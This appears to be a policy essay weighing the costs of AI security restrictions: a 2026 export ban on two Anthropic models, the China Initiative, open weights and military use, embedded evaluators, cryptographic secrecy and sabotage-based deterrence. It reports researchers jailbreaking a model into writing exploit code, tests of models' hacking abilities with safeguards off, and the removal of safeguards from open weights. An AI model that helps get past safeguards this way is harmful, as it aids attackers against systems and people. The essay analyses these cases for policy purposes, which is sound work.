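Government vetting may keep some spies out of an AI developer, but it may also put off applicants the developer needs, many of them from abroad. According to *Voices of Innovation*, an older study by Georgetown University's CSET, 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated in other countries. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) covers 675 researchers who had papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among those working at American institutions, 31 percent had taken their first degree in the United States and 27 percent in China.

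A rule that barred foreigners from sensitive work would exclude a large part of the staff, including some of the engineers who protect the systems. In June 2026 the US government imposed such a rule on two AI models.

### Cutting off foreign users

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a government licence before giving either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees.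 Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick based the controls partly on a rule against letting controlled items reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave this worry some factual support. But nobody had used the rule before to require a licence for every foreigner in the world, and the Commerce Department had long advised companies that using software over the internet from abroad did not count as an export.

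There was a reasonable case for acting quickly. An enemy that can open an account with a model that finds unknown software flaws can use it against a contractor without stealing the weights. According to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), an official told Axios that the government meant the lockdown to last until its own national security systems were stronger, possibly within a few weeks. A senior official in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's response to problems with the release. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That would strengthen the government's case, but the report comes from a single source.

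The known trigger for the ban was weaker. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company then tried eight other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and that all of them could write the same code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but other researchers could repeat the test. If Anthropic is right, a foreign military could have got the same help elsewhere on the day of the ban.

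On 26 June the government sent a second letter exempting selected partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted all the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the Amazon researchers' method in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and to provide staff to help test them.

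The order also hurt the Americans and their allies. Companies lost a tool that some had hoped to use to find flaws in their own software, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the security industry. A customer with employees in Canada sued the government. According to Lawfare, the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the order and advertised that any company could download it and run it on its own machines. Z.ai can't have trained the model in a day, so the order probably affected how it advertised the model more than the model itself. But Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, points out that the administration had been trying to persuade other countries to adopt American AI.

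Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, compare the order with American control of satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to others in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Europe did so despite decades of alliance with Washington. The comparison is imperfect because few countries can build navigation satellites and even fewer can train a leading AI model. Allies that can't train one may settle for a Chinese open-weight model.

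The government had a less disruptive method. In the same month, it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to vetted partners first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Vetting organisations is slow, but it takes account of what a customer does and how well it protects its accounts, which nationality does not reveal. If Anthropic had found a way to separate its users by nationality, an American working for a foreign intelligence service could have kept using the models under the June order.

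### The China Initiative and the researchers who left

The Fable 5 ban lasted less than three weeks, too short to show whether such measures drive researchers away. The China Initiative, which the US Justice Department began in 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage, offers more evidence. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, say that it mostly pursued university scientists of Chinese origin, often for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions when they applied for federal grants. It publicly investigated about 150 academics and charged about two dozen. Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, lost his laboratory after his arrest in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. The department formally ended the programme on 23 February 2022, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*.

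The China Initiative responded to a real problem. Chinese hackers had stolen files from military contractors, and a government that pays for research can fairly ask who else is paying the researcher. But in *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022) saw very little evidence, if any, that investigators had found trade secrets passing to China prematurely. Thorp edits the *Science* journals, so many of the scientists under suspicion were potential authors. University scientists publish most of their results and seldom hold delivery schedules or targeting software, so the programme was poorly suited to countering spying that helps an enemy plan military operations.

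It is difficult to measure how many people the China Initiative drove away. Xie and colleagues used the addresses on scientific papers to count researchers of Chinese origin who moved back to China. By 2018 the yearly number of junior returnees was already four to five times its 2005–2010 level. By 2021 it was five to six times that level, except in the life sciences. Some of the later increase would probably have happened without the initiative, because Chinese universities were offering more money and better posts.

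Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. They found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Many of those who had thought about leaving may not do so, and they warn that two biases in the survey probably exaggerate the harm. They ran it for an organisation that scientists had founded in response to Chen's arrest, so people with strong feelings about the initiative may have been more likely to reply.

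*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) offers weaker evidence. About half of the 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in its sample had joined American universities since 2018, which the researchers take as a sign that older colleagues had left. But the same data show the group growing by about 10 percent a year, and a group that grows at this rate consists largely of recent arrivals even if nobody leaves:

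share who arrived in the past seven years = 1 − 1 / 1.1⁷ ≈ 49%

The best evidence about AI researchers is more reassuring. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 people in their 2019 sample who had studied in China and were working in the United States. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three had gone elsewhere. Because the sample is small, the true share leaving for China could be about 5 to 18 percent. Even a few departures can matter a great deal, since one of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, the company that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude.

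A Hoover Institution study of DeepSeek's researchers found that 70.3 percent of those who had worked in more than one country ended up in China. This seems to contradict the earlier finding because the studies started from different groups. A Chinese company's staff will include many people who returned to China and few who stayed in America.

Arrivals have changed more than departures. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, including an 80 percent fall in the last year. This implies that the number was about 55 percent of its 2017 level a year earlier (0.11 / 0.20 = 0.55), so about half of the fall since 2017 came in a single year, long after the China Initiative had ended. Immigration policy, a hostile climate and better jobs elsewhere could all have contributed,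 but the totals don't show how much each did.

Restrictions can also harm the work of people who stay. The National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research, began investigating foreign links in 2018. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared about 35,000 American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with about 78,000 who had worked only with colleagues in other countries. After the investigations began, the first group's output of papers fell by only about 2 percent relative to the second group's, but citations of their papers fell by about 10 percent. The first group's earlier lead began to shrink in 2019, before the pandemic, although China's Covid restrictions may explain part of the later change. AI companies depend less on federal grants, so the effect on them could be smaller.

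### China's limits on its own researchers

China has also restricted travel by its own AI researchers. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information or that the Americans might detain them. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

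Beijing has reason to worry about its experts travelling, since the CIA openly recruits Chinese officials and a conference is a convenient place to meet an expert. Travel limits prevent such meetings but not approaches by email, the most common channel in the American figures on cleared contractors. The limits also cut researchers off from the informal conversations in which people learn which experiments failed.

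American restrictions tend to push foreigners out, while Chinese ones keep citizens in. A Chinese engineer in California who is thinking of going home has to consider that leaving China again might be difficult. China's restrictions may therefore help American companies keep staff who might otherwise leave because of American suspicion. There is no good public measurement of either effect.

### Published research and open weights

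Anyone who publishes a paper or model weights gives them to both allies and enemies. The main advantage of open weights for an enemy is privacy. The Iranian user who asked Claude to help compile handbooks on American warships left a record that Anthropic could read. The same person could have run an open-weight model on a computer in Iran without its developer knowing. Someone with the weights can also remove the model's safeguards or train it further on secret military documents.

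Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (2024) describes ChatBIT, a system built to process intelligence and answer questions that help commanders make decisions. Researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the army's Academy of Military Science, adapted it from an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama model. Meta's terms banned military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them. The researchers used an old model and only 100,000 military dialogue records, so ChatBIT is better evidence of their interest than of what Chinese forces had in service.

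By July 2026 the best open models had become much more capable, but they still trailed the best closed ones at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI. In one test the models had to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of attack in none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged about 20. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert some 20 hours to get through, Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts, against six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not have got those results from them, but an enemy who downloads an open model faces no such obstacle.

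Openness also has military benefits for the countries that publish. The Pentagon can run Nvidia's Nemotron without depending on a company that might object to how it uses the model. Outside researchers can look for hidden backdoors in an open model, and a defender can test vehicle camouflage against it as easily as an attacker can. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open weights to smaller countries as one protection against losing access to American models. But they warn that China could stop publishing its best models if it came to see them as a danger to its interests.

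Governments have had little success in controlling software once it is public. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the knowledge spread through papers and free programs, and by 2000 it had dropped most of the restrictions. AI is somewhat easier to control because training a leading model takes enormous computing power, so only a few companies have models worth withholding. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before the main obligations took effect.

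Withholding a model's weights keeps its capabilities from an enemy only until a rival publishes a similar model. If a Chinese company does so three months later, the restriction has delayed the enemy by three months, which could be valuable just before a war but would otherwise matter little. A permanent ban on open weights in one country is therefore hard to justify by military planning alone. A ban could be easier to justify for a model far ahead of every published one, since nobody can recall the weights after releasing them.

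The Pentagon could protect itself with less loss of openness by keeping quiet about which open model it uses, though Palantir has already named Nemotron. An enemy can download every open model, but testing a disguise against 30 of them takes much longer than testing it against the right one. Officials could still tell Congress in private which model they use, since the lack of information about military AI has already caused complaints there.

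Papers that describe a weakness call for a different compromise, which is to delay publication while the weakness is fixed. The Microsoft researchers who studied encrypted chatbot traffic gave providers several months to fix their services before publishing, and other researchers could then use the paper to check the fixes. A company that refuses to publish gives up those checks, and its customers may not learn that they need to act.

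### Letting outsiders check

An outside assessor can't judge a model's dangers from the answers the public sees. The most useful evidence includes internal test results, records of failures and the developer's experiments, which a spy would also want.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank they supervise. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

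METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) shows how inside access can reveal what outsiders could hardly discover from the finished models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. It also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

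Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's staff saw the evidence and Anthropic could not change their conclusion, so the published estimate is much more credible than a company's unsupported claim, but readers still can't check it. The redacted passages may have been short and still contained what mattered most to the argument.

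OpenAI's arrangements have similar limits. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The agreed scope keeps assessors away from secrets they don't need, but it can also stop them from investigating a problem nobody expected when they signed.

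The security risk from letting six assessors copy a model's weights is fairly small. If 30 employees already have this access and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of giving a spy a way in, adding six assessors with the same chance raises the total annual risk from about 3.0 to 3.5 percent. Assessors may not need this access, because they can run most tests through the same restricted interface as other researchers.

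The assessors' notes and reports may be a greater risk, because they are much easier to steal than a set of weights. METR also works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a spy who got into its systems might learn about two developers at once. The companies can reduce this danger by keeping the evidence on their own computers and requiring assessors to analyse it there. METR could reduce it further by assigning different people to each company.

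The reason for a redaction also matters. Anthropic said it was worried that competitors might copy its methods, which is a legitimate commercial and safety concern. But an enemy planning an attack would learn little from the speed of Anthropic's research. A list of inputs that fool a military model deserves stricter protection than a chart of research progress. If a company hides such a chart, it could let a second assessor read it and say publicly whether the chart supports the first assessor's conclusion.

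### Discoveries that governments want to keep secret

AI models have also begun to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects secret messages and proves who sent them. An enemy that could break the encryption on contractors' email and on the AI models in captured drones could get that information without recruiting anyone or installing a microphone.

In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. On 5 December they published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced no pause and said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were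 adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The case for secrecy is that publishing an attack on encryption helps criminals and hostile states immediately, while replacing the encryption in ships, banks and weapons takes years. The NSA also breaks foreign codes, so it may want to keep a weakness secret and exploit it. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed to the request.

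Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who shared the 2012 Turing Award, argues against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). She supports careful disclosure but thinks nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If a hostile state finds the same weakness, a country that stopped looking will have fewer people able to replace the broken system.

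An older case supports parts of both arguments. In the 1970s IBM engineers designed DES, which became the US government's encryption standard. They discovered a powerful way to attack such systems, strengthened DES against it and, after talking to the NSA, kept the method secret. It stayed secret for some 16 years, until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir found it independently and published it around 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM engineers, confirmed this account in 1994. Because DES already resisted the method, the secrecy did not leave its users exposed to it.

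Secrets of this kind may not last nearly as long now, because several organisations have similar AI models. Suppose four other groups are looking for the same weakness and each has a 10 percent chance of finding it in any given month:

chance that someone finds it within a month = 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

chance that someone finds it within six months = 1 − 0.9²⁴ ≈ 92%

With these invented figures, keeping a weakness secret for a month would usually give defenders a head start, but keeping it secret for a year would mostly hide it from the people who need to fix it. The result depends heavily on how many groups have a good enough model, and the NSA may know more about that than the companies do.

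Someone can also steal the details of a flaw that is kept secret. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for its own use. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it, and a month later the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. A small team that holds the details of every unfixed weakness would be an attractive target, because a thief could use them in the same way.

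### Whether rivals should see each other's AI projects

Secrecy can make a country less safe, because a government that can't see what a rival is building may assume the worst and attack first. The arguments so far don't account for this risk, because they are based on the assumption that a country is safer when its enemies know less.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply this idea to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google and Wang was then head of Scale AI. They argue that a state close to building superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) would alarm its rivals, because it might use the technology to dominate them or lose control of it. The rivals would try to stop the project, first by spying on it, then by sabotaging its computers and, if necessary, by attacking its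 data centres. A state that expects this has less reason to race to build superintelligence. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

Deterrence of this kind requires each side to see enough of the other's work. A simple calculation shows what else it requires:

chance that a race succeeds = 1 − (chance rivals notice in time × chance sabotage works)

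Visibility deters a race only if rivals can act on what they see. If rivals have a 90 percent chance of noticing a project and an 80 percent chance of stopping it once they notice, a race has a 28 percent chance of success. If better security cuts the chance of noticing to 30 percent, the chance of success rises to 76 percent, making a race much more tempting. But if sabotage would stop the project only 30 percent of the time, a race has a 73 percent chance of success even when rivals have a 90 percent chance of noticing.

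Critics doubt that states can deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Peter Wildeford's *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) argues that states have a limited view of their rivals' progress and that sabotage may only delay a project. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but nobody knows exactly which training run would be dangerous. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, also questions the nuclear analogy. An attack on a data centre could start the war that the strategy is meant to prevent. A defender of the strategy can reply that states are likely to consider sabotage anyway, so they would do better to discuss its limits in advance.

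Even if the strategy is right, developers still have reason to protect their networks from spies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves want strong protection for model weights, so that terrorists and other hostile groups can't get them. A foreign service that breaks in to learn how large a project is could also copy the weights. It could also take a list of the conditions in which a targeting model fails, which would make an attack more attractive.

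Governments can let rivals see some things without exposing others. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with the satellites that each used to check the other's compliance with arms limits. Each side could count missile silos without learning how to disable the missiles. An AI agreement could cover the number of chips in a data centre, the size of a training run and whether humans approve strikes. Checking these would be harder than counting silos because identical chips can run hospital software or train a weapon's software, and there is no agreed way to tell these uses apart from outside.

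### Which restrictions are worth their cost

Isolating the weights of closed models greatly improves security with a modest loss of openness. Researchers can still run experiments and customers can still use the model, though some research may slow down. Engineers of any nationality, as well as assessors, can work through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, so the company doesn't have to guess which engineers are disloyal.

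Protecting usage records is also worthwhile, particularly for military customers. Other researchers and allied companies lose nothing when they can't read a headquarters' questions to a chatbot. The main drawback is that misuse becomes harder to catch. Anthropic said in its June statement that it had made 30 days' retention of customer data a condition of using Fable 5, so that it could find and stop attempts to get around its safeguards. With 30-day retention, an intruder who went unnoticed for six months could still read about seven months of requests, but not the years that a company might otherwise have kept. Military customers can keep their own records, because they have their own reasons to look for misuse and their own staff with clearances.

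Companies and officials can also withhold details that matter mainly to an attacker, such as which open model a system uses, how high its drones usually fly or in what weather its detector fails. Scientists rarely need these details to advance the field. Short delays before publishing a weakness also do little harm to research, as long as somebody is using the time to fix it and the delay has an end date.

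No longer releasing the weights of the most capable open models is a harder case because both the gain in security and the loss of openness can be large. The gain depends on how far a model is ahead of what an enemy can already download, so a company or government would have to judge each release separately.

Restrictions by nationality have the worst record. They exclude many loyal people for each spy they keep out, and they miss spies who are citizens. The June order also took a defensive tool away from Americans, while other models still offered the abilities that had prompted it. Travel bans, worldwide shutdowns and investigations that treat an undeclared Chinese grant as a sign of spying have some of the same faults.

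Keeping cryptographic weaknesses secret indefinitely does nearly as much harm, because users won't replace a system they still believe is safe. Hiding an assessor's main evidence is less harmful if another independent reader can see it. Otherwise, the public has to accept the developer's choice of what to hide, even when the evidence would be of little use to an enemy.
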